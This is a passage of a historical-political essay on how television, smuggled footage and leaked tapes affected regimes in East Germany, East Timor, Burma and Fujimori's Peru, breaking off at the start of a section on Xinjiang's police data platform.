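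Kern and Hainmueller think the reason was entertainment. Television raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and evenings with Western films and shows may have made the rest of life more bearable. Applications to emigrate follow the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception averaged 6.0 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. After residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials asked their superiors to leave it there because people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The Politburo allowed most private dishes in August 1988.

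The method assumes that television was the only difference between Dresden and the other districts that affected these answers. Kern and Hainmueller compared housing, pollution, doctors, divorce and the 1946 election results, and found Dresden much like the rest. They also found a similar effect in an earlier survey, using a small group from Greifswald, a northern town with little reception, in place of Dresden. But the respondents were young, and their answers describe ordinary viewing in the last winter before the mass protests. People who watched West German quiz shows in 1988 could have responded differently to pictures of 70,000 marchers in 1989.

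### Television and protest

Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched counties that had no West German television with similar counties that did, and compared how quickly and how far protest spread in each group during the revolution. He found no evidence of a difference. A survey of college students also gave no evidence that watching Western television had made them more likely to protest.

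*Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that this matters for Kuran and Lohmann because, if news of other people's protests sets off a cascade, areas with better news should have protested sooner or more. The post also noted that the paired counties might have differed in some other way, though its writer couldn't think of one.

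Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern then used better data in a study they describe in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They estimated signal strength across the country from the terrain and the West German transmitters, and collected 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. Most of these came from police and Stasi records, so the count did not depend on what Western reporters had noticed. After allowing for more than 20 differences between counties, they found that reception made no difference to the likelihood of protest. They also found no effect in the weeks before the Wall opened, when uncensored news was scarcer.

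These results are a serious problem for the popular account, and early events in Dresden support them. Thousands of people clashed with police at the city's main station on 4 October, and by 8 October city officials had agreed to talk to the protesters. Both happened in the area with the worst reception, before anyone had filmed the Leipzig march. However, Dresden had its own trigger, because trains carrying emigrants from Prague to the West passed through the city.

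The studies can't rule out every way the film might have mattered. People in counties without Western television may have heard about the march within a day from Western radio or from relatives who telephoned. If they had, the comparison would measure only what the pictures added to the news. It would also miss any effect on the whole country at once, for example if the broadcast frightened the Politburo into removing its leader, Erich Honecker. The researchers urge caution because there is too little good evidence about media and protest under dictatorships to support broad claims in either direction.

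Personal contact may have mattered more than broadcasts. When a friend says she is going to the march and asks you to come, you learn something about your own risk that you can't learn from a newsreader. Stegmann (2018) studied a 1972 agreement that made it easier for West Germans to visit some East German districts than others. Districts with fewer restrictions had more visitors, and they had more protest during the revolution. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes* (Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, 2018) concludes that social ties probably helped to spread the 1953 uprising and finds no such role for radio.

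The case that television influenced events is stronger for the night the Wall opened, though the Leipzig tape played no part in it. On 9 November a Party spokesman announced new travel rules and wrongly said they took effect immediately. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle argues that Western news programmes then reported the border as open while most crossings were still closed, and that viewers who went to see for themselves forced the guards to open it.

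Without the tape, East German communism would very probably still have collapsed that autumn. People were leaving through Hungary, the country was in debt, and the Leipzig crowd had grown every week without the film. State television reported the demonstration of 23 October, with about 150,000 people, in a bulletin that survives as Deutsche Kinemathek's *Aktuelle Kamera, October 23, 1989* (1989). Schefke and Radomski probably sped up the collapse by days or weeks at most. The march itself was a much clearer check on the police, because in a single evening it stopped them from breaking up the Monday demonstrations.

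### What the Stasi knew

Surveillance had given the leadership plenty of warning. On 1 June 1989 the Stasi reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it described as the hard core. It had informers in many of the groups. On 31 August the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of 1953 was about to break out. One colonel said it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

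The Stasi knew the activists well, but by October the activists were a tiny part of the crowd. In the threshold model's terms, the Stasi had files on the people with thresholds near 0, while the outcome depended on tens of thousands of others who had never done anything to warrant a file. Many of them probably didn't know what they would do until they saw how many had come. In the youth survey less than a year before, 78% had said they felt closely attached to East Germany. Some may have hidden their opinions even though the survey was anonymous. Others may have been attached to the country but not its rulers, or may have changed their minds over the summer.

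Better forecasts would have helped the leadership only if it could have acted on them. It might have put more police in Leipzig or arrested organisers earlier, though there were few organisers to arrest, since people came mostly through friends and workmates. Once the marchers were on the ring road, the state needed someone willing to order an attack and enough men willing to carry it out. The leadership in Berlin did not give the order, Hackenberg did not want to give it alone, and the Soviet army was not going to rescue either of them if an attack went wrong. This is close to what Sharp would expect when a ruler loses his officials' cooperation, although few officials in Leipzig openly refused an order.

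On 4 December Leipzigers occupied the Stasi's district headquarters, where staff had been destroying files, and guarded the rest. Since 1992 a German law has let people read what the Stasi wrote about them.

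## Smuggled video from East Timor in 1991 and Burma in 2007

The police in Leipzig had given way before anyone saw film of the march. In Dili, the capital of East Timor, in November 1991, and in Rangoon, Burma's largest city, in September 2007, soldiers opened fire on protesters, and reporters smuggled out footage of the violence that was seen around the world. The East Timorese voted for independence less than eight years later and gained it. Burma's generals stayed in charge, relaxed their rule after 2010 and seized full power again in 2021.

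### The shooting at Santa Cruz

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony of nearly 700,000 people, in December 1975. The occupation led to a famine that killed up to 180,000 of them, according to *Dili*, a chapter of Brian Martin's book *Justice Ignited*. The United Nations condemned the invasion, but Indonesia was a large, friendly, anti-communist country, and Western governments kept giving it aid and weapons.

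In 1989 Indonesia began letting tourists and journalists into East Timor because it wanted investment. The independence movement, Fretilin, was running short of guerrillas, so it turned to peaceful protests in the towns and timed them for foreign visits. It planned a large one for a visit by Portuguese members of parliament in November 1991, but they cancelled. On 28 October Indonesian forces attacked a church where young activists were sheltering, and a man named Sebastião Gomes was killed. Fretilin then moved its protest to 12 November, during a memorial procession to his grave in Santa Cruz cemetery.

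About 3,000 people reached the cemetery. On the way, someone had stabbed an Indonesian major who went into the crowd to grab a flag. Foreign witnesses told the International Commission of Jurists, for its report *Blaming The Victims* (1992), that soldiers then marched up in formation and, without warning, fired automatic weapons into the crowd for two or three minutes. Two American reporters, Amy Goodman and Allan Nairn, had stood between the troops and the marchers, hoping the soldiers would hold back if they saw Westerners with recording equipment. Soldiers beat them both and fractured Nairn's skull.

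Max Stahl, a British filmmaker working for Yorkshire Television, was inside the cemetery filming. He buried his tapes in a grave before soldiers arrested him, and when they released him nine hours later he went back in the dark to dig them up. The Irish Times' *Footage of a massacre that changed history of Timor-Leste* reports that a UN expert on torture was visiting Dili but refused to get involved. Saskia Kouwenberg, a Dutch journalist and activist, agreed to help and left with ten minutes of film hidden in her underwear. According to the Swedish solidarity group Östtimorkommittén (2021), a fellow Dutchman rushed her through the airport before anyone could search her.

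Australia, the only country that had formally recognised the annexation, ordered its immigration officers in Darwin to search Stahl's luggage when he flew out later that month. By then he had given his film to couriers.

Dutch television showed the pictures first, and British and other broadcasters followed. Tom Hyland, a Dublin bus driver, saw them on Channel 4 News and founded an Irish solidarity campaign the next day, according to *Treasured son of Timor Leste* (Shanks, 2023). Stahl used a video camera and a brave courier, but he also had the support of a British television company and the Timorese resistance. Four days before the massacre, he interviewed a guerrilla commander in a tunnel, and a guide nicknamed "Brother Nutcase" carried the interview tapes to Dili.

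### How many people died

Nobody has established the death toll, partly because the authorities disposed of bodies before families could identify them. East Timor's truth commission collected some of the counts below in *Unlawful Killings and Enforced Disappearances*. The later government figures come from Green Left's *New report on Dili massacre* (1992), and the earliest outside estimate comes from Amnesty International's *The Santa Cruz Massacre*.

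| Who counted | When | Killed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 14 November 1991 | 50 to 100 | – |
| Indonesian government | 29 November 1991 | 19 | 56 |
| International Commission of Jurists | February 1992 | 50 to 200 | – |
| Indonesian government, revised | By September 1992 | 50 | 90 |
| Two Portuguese organisations | January 1993 | 271 | 250 |

Most later accounts repeat the figure of 271, but Stahl (2020), in *Max Stahl om den 12 november 2020*, was unsure of it. He knew of a shorter list of 68 people that gave surnames and photographs. The longer list had only first names, and some of the people on it may have turned up later.

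The government's figures are harder to believe. The government produced medical files on 91 wounded people at the trial of one protest organiser, but an internal military investigation had counted about 400 wounded at the hospital, close to the 382 on the Portuguese list. The truth commission briefly surveyed some neighbourhoods in Dili, added names from its own interviews and found 72 people still missing. The commission thought 200 was a reasonable estimate for the whole country. The death toll is therefore probably at least 68 and may well exceed 200.

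### How governments try to prevent backfire

The massacre was meant to frighten supporters of independence, and it won them support abroad instead. This is backfire, as in the Nixon administration's pursuit of Ellsberg, but on a much larger scale. Martin argues that brutality alone doesn't produce it. People must see the violence as unjust, and they must hear about it from someone they believe. Governments know this, and he lists five ways in which they try to keep outrage down. Indonesia used all of them after Santa Cruz:

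- Covering up. The authorities cut telephone links to the outside world, and officials buried 19 bodies the next day, 18 of them unidentified. When an Indonesian magazine printed eyewitness accounts in January, three of its editors lost their jobs after veiled warnings from the military, according to Human Rights Watch's *Anatomy of Press Censorship in Indonesia* (1992).
- Devaluing the victims. Try Sutrisno, commander of the armed forces, told graduates of a defence institute that the protesters were "scum" and "ill-bred people who have to be shot".
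- Reinterpreting the event. Officials said that armed separatists had attacked the troops with grenades. The army's list of captured guns kept changing, while the civilian police listed no guns at all. Of 43 wounded people with bullet wounds in the medical files, 21 had wounds from behind.
- Using official channels. President Suharto appointed a commission of inquiry within a week, and it put most of the blame on the demonstrators. Courts martial sentenced ten low-ranking men to between 8 and 18 months. Civilian courts gave protest organisers between five years and life.
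- Intimidating people. Security forces took 308 people to police headquarters and tortured some of those they charged into confessing.

These methods had worked before. In 1981 Indonesian troops shot some 400 people after a group of guerrillas surrendered with their families. In August 1983, after a guerrilla attack, soldiers killed more than 1,000 Timorese, according to the provincial governor, who investigated the killings himself. Neither massacre drew an international response. An Australian minister suggested in 1983 that the guerrillas stop provoking the army.

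But 1983 and 1991 differed in more than the presence of a camera. The victims in 1983 lived in a war zone, whereas those in 1991 were unarmed mourners in a town. The Cold War had ended by then, so anti-communism was a weaker excuse. Soldiers also beat Western reporters, who could testify. Stahl noticed Timorese people smiling the morning after the massacre, because the foreigners had suffered too "and this, they believe, will be noticed".

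A closer comparison is with the killings at the military hospital the same day, which nobody filmed. Witnesses told the truth commission that soldiers killed wounded protesters there by crushing their heads with stones or giving them poisonous tablets. Two of the witnesses got out of the country and testified to a UN body in 1994, more than two years later, but their account never became nearly as well known as the shooting. The government, town and foreign public were the same in both cases, so the film probably accounts for much of the difference in attention.

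### From the film to the independence vote

Suharto removed two generals soon after the inquiry. A specialist whom Martin cites said that no Indonesian officers of their rank had suffered such public humiliation under Suharto. Their removal was a small check, since neither went to prison and the occupation continued.

In the United States, the film and the reporters' testimony led to the founding of a campaign group, the East Timor Action Network, and won over members of Congress. In October 1992 Congress cut off the grant that paid for Indonesian officers to train in America. The grant was worth only about $2 million a year, and the Pentagon kept training Indonesian special forces under another programme until 1998, when Nairn exposed it in *The Nation*.

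Pressure through development aid, which involved larger sums, failed. The Netherlands tried to attach human rights conditions to its aid. In March 1992 Suharto refused any more Dutch money and dissolved the group of donors that the Dutch chaired. The World Bank convened a new group without the Dutch. That summer the new group pledged nearly $5 billion, slightly more than the old one had promised the year before.

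The killing in East Timor didn't stop either. The truth commission's incomplete records show 25 killings and disappearances in 1995 and 39 in 1998. The film did more to keep the territory from being forgotten than to stop the killing. On the third anniversary of the massacre, 29 young Timorese climbed the fence of the American embassy in Jakarta and stayed for 12 days, as Della-Giacoma recalls in *Break-ins and breaking news*. In 1996 Bishop Carlos Belo and José Ramos-Horta, the resistance's chief diplomat, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

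*East Timor: Legacies of Violence* dates the real change to May 1998, when a financial crisis and street protests forced Suharto to resign. His successor, B. J. Habibie, offered the Timorese a vote. On 30 August 1999, seven years and nine months after the massacre, 78.5% of voters chose independence. The Indonesian army and the militias it had organised then carried out killings and arson across the territory. The truth commission documented 898 killings and disappearances in 1999, compared with 488 in the previous fourteen years combined.

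This time foreign governments acted within days. President Clinton suspended military ties and arms sales, and the International Monetary Fund held up talks on loans that Indonesia badly needed. Habibie agreed on 12 September to let in an international force.

Without Stahl's film, a vote in East Timor would probably have come later, and perhaps not at all. Habibie wanted to repair Indonesia's standing abroad, and he would have had less reason to start with East Timor if few foreigners had heard of it. But the journalist Hugh O'Shaughnessy gave the film too much credit when he called it the "death knell" of Indonesian rule, because the financial crisis would have come without it and Suharto would probably have fallen anyway.

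### Burma's undercover reporters

The army had ruled Burma, which it renamed Myanmar, since 1962. In August 2007 fuel prices jumped and people began to protest. Soldiers beat some monks who had joined in, and other monks gave the government until 17 September to apologise. When it didn't, the monks stopped accepting alms from the military. Meyer (2008) explains in *Yin and Yang* that this was a serious sanction in a Buddhist country, because people who can't give alms can't properly practise their religion. Tens of thousands of people joined the monks' marches, which became known as the Saffron Revolution.

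The Democratic Voice of Burma (DVB), a station that exiles ran from Oslo, had 30 undercover reporters in the streets, according to *Burma's Firewall Fighters* (2008), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). They filmed with small video cameras and sent most of their footage from internet cafés, using foreign servers to get round the government's blocks. DVB passed the footage to CNN, Al Jazeera and others. It also broadcast it by satellite back into Burma, where as many as a million people had satellite dishes. Meyer reports that the coverage led monks in other parts of the country to join the protests, but she gives no figures, and the East German studies are a reason to be careful with such claims.

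Few people in Rangoon could afford equipment that was cheap in Oslo. A mobile phone cost $3,000, and an internet connection cost $800, about two years' average pay. Many people rented phones by the call, which also made them harder to trace. DVB gave cameras and training to its few dozen reporters in Burma, so they didn't have to buy equipment at local prices.

The government owned all the broadcasters and controlled both internet providers, but it was bad at surveillance. A CPJ researcher visited 15 internet cafés in March 2008 and could open banned sites in all but one. Bertil Lintner, a writer on Burmese politics, told him that the generals had neither China's technology nor Vietnam's manpower. An exiled editor attributed this weakness to a 2004 purge of military intelligence, which had removed many officers trained in monitoring. The army's advantage over the protesters was therefore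 much smaller in surveillance than in force.

On 27 September 2007 a soldier shot Kenji Nagai, a Japanese video journalist, at close range. A reporter for the Democratic Voice of Burma (DVB) filmed it from a rooftop and sent the clip to Oslo over a portable satellite link. DVB says news programmes worldwide were showing it within two hours. *Media Systems Dependency, Symbolic Power, and Human Rights Online Video* (Brough and Li, 2013) reports that Fuji TV showed the clip in Japan, a viewer posted it on YouTube, and British and other newspapers linked to the YouTube video. Japan, one of the few rich countries still giving Burma aid, cancelled a grant of about $4.7 million.

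### The internet cut-off and the arrests

The government began shutting down the internet the same day. CPJ says the closure lasted four days, while Brough and Li say it lasted nearly two weeks. They may be counting differently, since Meyer found that service came back for only a few hours a day. Nepal's king had done something similar when he seized power in 2005, though a Harvard researcher quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Downloading the Burma uprising* said he knew of no other state that had turned off the internet before a crackdown.

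The internet shutdown worked in the short term. Exiles who ran Burmese news sites said the flow of pictures fell to almost nothing. But some footage had already left the country, and the government could not keep the internet closed for long because businesses relied on it too.

The government initially reported 10 deaths. CPJ puts the toll at 31 or more, with nearly 3,000 arrests. In May 2008, five DVB reporters were in prison and the station could not locate another five. A court later sentenced one young DVB reporter to 27 years in prison.

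The footage put people in danger. An exiled activist told Meyer that the authorities used published pictures to identify and arrest protesters, and that foreign news agencies had probably not thought about this when they showed people's faces. Nobody knows how many arrests resulted. Samizdat carried less of this risk because a seized typescript could lead the KGB to one typist, while a few seconds of video could show the police hundreds of faces.

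Some exiles argued that the cameras also saved lives. One veteran of the 1988 uprising, when the army killed perhaps 3,000 people and few pictures got out, said that soldiers "didn't shoot as much" in 2007 because so many people could photograph them. The death toll was much lower in 2007, but the protests were also shorter and smaller, and Buddhist soldiers may have been reluctant to fire on monks. The army instead raided monasteries at night, when fewer cameras were present. It may have done so because the generals cared about being filmed, or simply because sleeping people are easier to arrest.

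### Did *Burma VJ* help free Aung San Suu Kyi?

Anders Østergaard's documentary *Burma VJ* (2008) used the reporters' footage to tell their story, and an estimated 30 million people saw the film on television. Doc Impact Hi5's web page *Burma VJ*, which promotes films that led to change, says political pressure after the film "helped bring about" the release of opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi in November 2010.

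The filmmakers were more careful, at least at first. In BRITDOC's *Burma VJ*, a report on the film's impact, they "do not claim any connection" between the two. They then come close to claiming one by adding that her release resulted from international pressure and that such pressure grows with public awareness.

The dates don't support claims that the film helped free Suu Kyi. It was already winning prizes in late 2008, and in August 2009 a court sentenced her to another 18 months of house arrest because an American had swum to her home uninvited. Campaigners connected with the film wanted her released before the 2010 election, according to Dogwoof's *Puma Creative Award Nominee*. The generals released her six days after the vote, when she could no longer affect the result. Human Rights Watch (2011) called the election a sham and noted that her detention order had expired.

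Other campaigns could make the same claim. Amnesty International (2010) had been asking for her release for more than 20 years. Communication Arts' *Human Rights Watch* lists her release among the successes of an art installation and petition. With so many people demanding it, anyone campaigning in November 2010 could seem to have achieved it. The film may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that it brought her release forward. The film probably did more for DVB, which reported a rise in donations and said that its network had grown to 100 reporters by 2011.

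### The opening after 2010

Thein Sein, a former general, became president in 2011. His government signed ceasefires with several ethnic armies, freed hundreds of political prisoners and relaxed censorship, and Suu Kyi entered parliament in 2012. Brough and Li think the Saffron Revolution contributed to these reforms, along with economic and geopolitical causes.

Most of the opening would probably have happened without the video, because the other causes look stronger. In 2003, four years before the footage, the generals announced a plan for a controlled return to elections. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, along with the ministries that ran the armed forces, the police and the borders, so they could hold elections without risking much. They also wanted to end Western sanctions and depend less on China. In 2011 Thein Sein suspended a huge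 Chinese dam project, which is easier to explain by the wish to depend less on China than by the footage of monks.

The army had also kept the means to end it. Suu Kyi's party won a landslide in November 2020, and on 1 February 2021 the military arrested her and took power, according to PEN America's *Stolen Freedoms* (2024). CIMA's *Media Reform amid Political Upheaval* (2022) reports that the military disrupted the internet and mobile phones within hours. The cut-off therefore came at the start of the crackdown instead of halfway through it, as in 2007.

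### What foreign governments could withhold

The governments most upset by the pictures from Rangoon had little left to withhold from Burma. The United States had banned new investment in 1997 and imports in 2003, and the European Union had an arms embargo. Burma's neighbours had far more leverage. Thailand was paying the generals more than $2 billion a year for natural gas, and China sold them weapons. In January 2007 China and Russia had vetoed a UN resolution criticising Burma. People in Beijing and Bangkok could see the same footage as people in London, but the Chinese and Thai governments did not want to use their leverage.

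Indonesia, by contrast, depended on the countries where Stahl's film had caused the most anger. They trained its officers, sold it weapons and had a large say in whether it got loans. Western governments had been able to use this leverage since 1975, but in 1992 they gave Suharto more aid than before. By September 1999 a financial crisis unrelated to the film had made Indonesia desperate for loans, and the film and eight years of campaigning had made it embarrassing for Western leaders to look away.

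The two armies also faced different demands. Indonesia's generals could give up a small territory, whose annexation the UN had never accepted, and keep their careers in Jakarta. The Burmese protesters wanted their country's generals to give up power, and the generals might have refused even if they had needed Western loans as badly as Indonesia did.

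## Peru 2000: a bribery tape and the fall of Fujimori

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's National Intelligence Service (SIN), recorded himself bribing people who could have restrained President Alberto Fujimori. In East Timor and Burma, by contrast, reporters shot the film that embarrassed the armies. On 14 September 2000 two opposition congressmen showed one of Montesinos's tapes to the press. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and on 21 November Congress removed him.

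### How Montesinos bought control

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, when Peru was suffering from hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. In 1992 he closed Congress with the army's support. The United States and the Organization of American States (OAS) threatened to withhold money, so he restored a legislature and elections. The political scientist Catherine Conaghan argues in *The Permanent Coup* (2005) that he brought these institutions back to satisfy foreigners while making sure they could not restrain him.

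Montesinos did much of this by paying people. The economist John McMillan pointed out in American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* that officials usually take bribes to get rich, but Montesinos paid bribes to exercise power. He also got rich, and investigators later traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts.

*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs Montesinos's bribery system from his records. The SIN's secret budget gave him about $1.1 million a month to spend as he liked, and by 2000 the interior ministry and the armed forces were adding about $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash. No court would enforce a bribe, so he usually paid in monthly instalments, which gave recipients a reason to keep their side of the deal. Legislators who changed parties signed a receipt and a promise to take instructions. The owners of Channel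 2 signed a contract that let him review each day's news before it went out and charged him 1% a day if he paid late.

Montesinos spent less cash on the army because he controlled promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

Montesinos had several reasons to film these deals. A tape showed the other person taking the money, so anyone who turned on him risked prison too. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man with so much evidence. And he was dealing with more than 1,600 people, so he probably needed records of what each had promised. But releasing a tape would also ruin Montesinos, so he could carry out the threat only if he was finished anyway. An opponent who got hold of a tape could release it without that risk.

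### From the archive to the street

Alberto Kouri won a seat in Congress in 2000 for the main opposition party and then joined Fujimori's. The tape showed him being paid to switch. He sat on a sofa in Montesinos's office, signed a document and accepted $15,000 in cash. The recording lasted 56 minutes and had poor sound, according to AP's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal*, but the payment took less than two minutes.

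McMillan and Zoido say that Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper, took the tape from his office. How it reached the opposition is less clear. Montesinos later complained that his opponents had paid a public official $100,000 for it, nearly seven times the bribe it recorded. Luis Iberico, one of the two congressmen who released it, replied in Congreso de la República's *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos que terminaron* (2004) that they had done nothing irregular and had acted in Peru's interest. His reply stops short of denying a payment. Iberico also had a personal grievance. He had been a television journalist until Montesinos paid the owner of Channel 9 $50,000 to fire him and a colleague.

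Iberico and Fernando Olivera showed the tape at a Lima hotel. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down and told them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But he had never bought off Channel N, a cable channel owned by the newspaper *El Comercio*, which had only tens of thousands of subscribers. The channel showed the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford cable, and people in the crowds could see that everyone around them knew too.

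The larger channels then broadcast the tape too, perhaps because ignoring it had become pointless. The BBC's *The video that shocked Peru* (2000) reports that Kouri said the money was a loan for a truck to take food to the poor. His story was so implausible that it may have spread the news further.

The government came apart over the next two months:

- On 16 September Fujimori said he would hold new elections without standing in them, and would close the SIN.
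- On 24 September Montesinos flew to Panama. He came back a month later, and Fujimori led a televised search for him.
- On 29 October Montesinos escaped by yacht. A few days later Swiss authorities disclosed that they had frozen about $48 million linked to him.
- On 13 November Fujimori left for a summit in Brunei and went on from there to Tokyo.
- On 16 November an opposition member, Valentín Paniagua, became head of Congress, which showed that Fujimori had lost his majority.
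- On 19 November Fujimori's prime minister announced that the president was resigning from a Tokyo hotel. The Global Nonviolent Action Database dates his fax to 20 November, possibly because Tokyo is 14 hours ahead of Lima.
- On 21 November Congress refused the resignation and declared him morally unfit for office instead. Paniagua became president the next day.

### What the bribe records show

McMillan and Zoido used transcripts of 66 meetings, receipts they got from a journalist, reports by congressional investigators and testimony from former insiders, some of whom were seeking shorter sentences. They also interviewed officials, journalists and the two chief prosecutors. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to win Fujimori a third term.

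| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The judges' total is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of the judges and assumed the amounts. Their figures for Channel 5 also conflict. In the text, they put its bribe close to Channel 2's $500,000 a month, but their table of payments lists a $9 million contract. The television total fits the $9 million figure better, if that contract ran for about six months as the other two did.

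McMillan and Zoido infer that Montesinos saw television as the strongest check on the government, since he paid so much more to disable it. Economists call this revealed preference, which means judging what people value by what they are willing to pay. They argue that controlling the media was valuable to him on its own, while controlling the judges added to that value but was worthless without the media.

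The prices could also reflect bargaining power, as McMillan and Zoido recognise. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority and had 69 opposition members to choose from. He bribed twelve who changed parties and five who stayed in their parties as informants. On the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five judges. But he needed every large television channel, because any one that stayed independent could broadcast damaging stories.

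A hypothetical example shows how much larger a television owner's bribe could be than a legislator's. Suppose that losing Congress or losing television would each cost Montesinos $12 million a month, and that any legislator or owner would cooperate for as little as $10,000 a month. If a legislator asks for more, Montesinos can try another, so the price stays near $10,000. But he can't replace any of the five private television owners. If the six of them split the gain equally, each owner gets about $2 million, or about 200 times as much as a legislator, even though losing Congress would cost Montesinos just as much as losing television.

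The prices therefore can't show how much more Montesinos feared television than Congress or the courts. The tapes are better evidence because they recorded what he said. He dismissed *El Comercio* for printing only 80,000 copies and said he was worried about Channel 4, which reached 2 million people. He met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. At one of his meetings, a general said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." The bargaining explanation also partly depends on this fear, since an owner could demand a high price only if his broadcasts could do real damage.

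Even so, McMillan and Zoido go too far in suggesting that without the media Montesinos would have lost everything. In 1997 Channel 2, then owned by Baruch Ivcher, broadcast reports on the torture of SIN agents who had talked to the press and on Montesinos's unexplained income, but the government survived. It stripped the Israeli-born Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which barred him from owning a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to friendlier shareholders. Ivcher later said he had turned down $19 million beforehand. Seizing the channel provoked protests in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos preferred to pay.

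The list of bribes also omits checks on Montesinos's power that he didn't have to buy with cash. He took great care over the army, but the list doesn't include promotions. Losing the generals might have brought him down as quickly as losing the television channels did.

### Other reasons the government fell

By September 2000 Fujimori was in trouble. The economy had grown by an average of only 1.2% a year since 1998, compared with 4% over the decade. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, foreign observers, including an OAS mission, condemned the April election. Fujimori's main opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the second round. When Fujimori took office again in July, there were deadly clashes in Lima.

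On 21 August Fujimori and Montesinos announced that they had broken up a ring smuggling Jordanian rifles to Colombian guerrillas. Jordan replied that it had sold the rifles to Peru's government, and investigators came to suspect Montesinos of arranging the deal. The suspicion was especially damaging in Washington, which was helping Colombia fight the guerrillas. The CIA had reportedly paid Montesinos millions of dollars over the decade, and its Lima station chief had written to him in 1998 to express admiration. The German weekly Jungle World, citing The New York Times, attributes the sudden hostility between Montesinos and the Clinton administration to his failed propaganda campaign, very probably the August announcement.

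The tape then divided the two men. When Fujimori threatened to fire Montesinos, Montesinos mentioned his collection of tapes and said he could "set the prairie on fire". Their ability to ruin each other had held them together while things went well, but once one of them seemed likely to fall, it gave both a reason to act first.

Without the tape, these problems probably would not have driven Fujimori out in September. One August poll still put his approval at 53%. According to the Lima magazine Caretas (2000), the press had revealed in December 1999 that Montesinos had an unexplained income of $2.16 million a year. He kept his job. He could answer a newspaper's allegation with a denial and counteraccusations, but that was much harder with a film of him counting out the money.

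Secret recordings released in Ukraine the same year did not bring down President Leonid Kuchma. A bodyguard had recorded him ordering officials to manipulate votes and talking about getting rid of Georgy Gongadze, a journalist whose headless body was later found in a forest. An opposition politician released the tapes, and thousands of people protested. Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television, waited out the protests and stayed in office until January 2005. McMillan and Zoido think Fujimori fell and Kuchma didn't because Peru had a weak economy and a rigged election, and because Peruvians could see the bribe.

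Fujimori had also left in place some of the means of removing him. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* argues that the regime's electoral and institutional rules contributed to its fall. Montesinos could buy a majority in Congress, but Congress still had the legal power to dismiss a president. Its members had little reason to stay loyal once Montesinos could no longer pay or protect them.

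Without the tape, Fujimori would probably have remained president into 2001, though the recession and the loss of American support might have forced him out before his term ended in 2005. The tape therefore probably ended his presidency months or years early, a much larger check on the government than Stahl's film or the Burmese footage achieved on its own.

### The rest of the archive

The opposition had nothing like Montesinos's means of surveillance. He tapped the telephones of enemies and allies, and 25 screens on his office wall showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His opponents did not need their own cameras because he had already filmed the evidence. The tape was also hard to dismiss as a fabrication because his own staff had made it in his office. Stolen FBI memos and leaked police files from China are credible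 for the same reason.

A government that keeps such records therefore depends on the loyalty of the people who can reach them, and the more it records, the more damage one disloyal bookkeeper could do. But a leak may take years to happen, or never happen. According to McMillan and Zoido, only a fraction of the tapes that Congress held were public by 2004, and most of those had come out after Montesinos lost power. These later tapes did little to bring the government down, though they helped to convict people. About 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their dealings with his network.

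Fujimori understood how damaging the tapes could be. In November 2000 he had an aide pose as a prosecutor to search the home of Montesinos's wife, and in 2007 a Peruvian court sentenced him to six years in prison for it. Many Peruvians believe that he took several hundred tapes with him when he fled. Congress kept more than 1,600, and LUM, the state's museum of memory, has published a transcript of one meeting. In it, Montesinos tells legislators that business leaders have promised to support some planned laws even if Olivera, who later released the Kouri tape, calls the laws authoritarian.

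Venezuelan agents arrested Montesinos in June 2001, and Peruvian courts convicted him in a series of trials. By 2026 Fujimori's daughter Keiko was governing Peru. El Búho, a news outlet that opposes her, reported in the video *¡VOLVIÓ EL TÍO VLADI!* (2026) that her government had obtained powers in October that would make its intelligence agency about as strong as the SIN had been. El Búho also reported that Montesinos's lawyer expected him to move from prison to house arrest in November, and that Montesinos was willing to advise the government on crime without pay.

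## China: leaked Xinjiang files and automated policing

Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, is the closest existing case to an AI-enabled regime. Its police feed data on the whole population into a computer platform, which lists people for officers to investigate. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in camps, and the platform supplied many of the names.

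Like Montesinos in Peru, the Xinjiang police kept careful records, some of which reached foreign journalists in 2019 and 2022. Fujimori lost office within ten weeks of the first tape's release, but China's leaders dismissed the documents as fakes or lies and stayed in power. The main penalties came from abroad. Crowds in several Chinese cities may have achieved more in November 2022, when they held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. The government dropped its zero-Covid policy less than two weeks later, though it had other reasons too.

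### How the platform flags people

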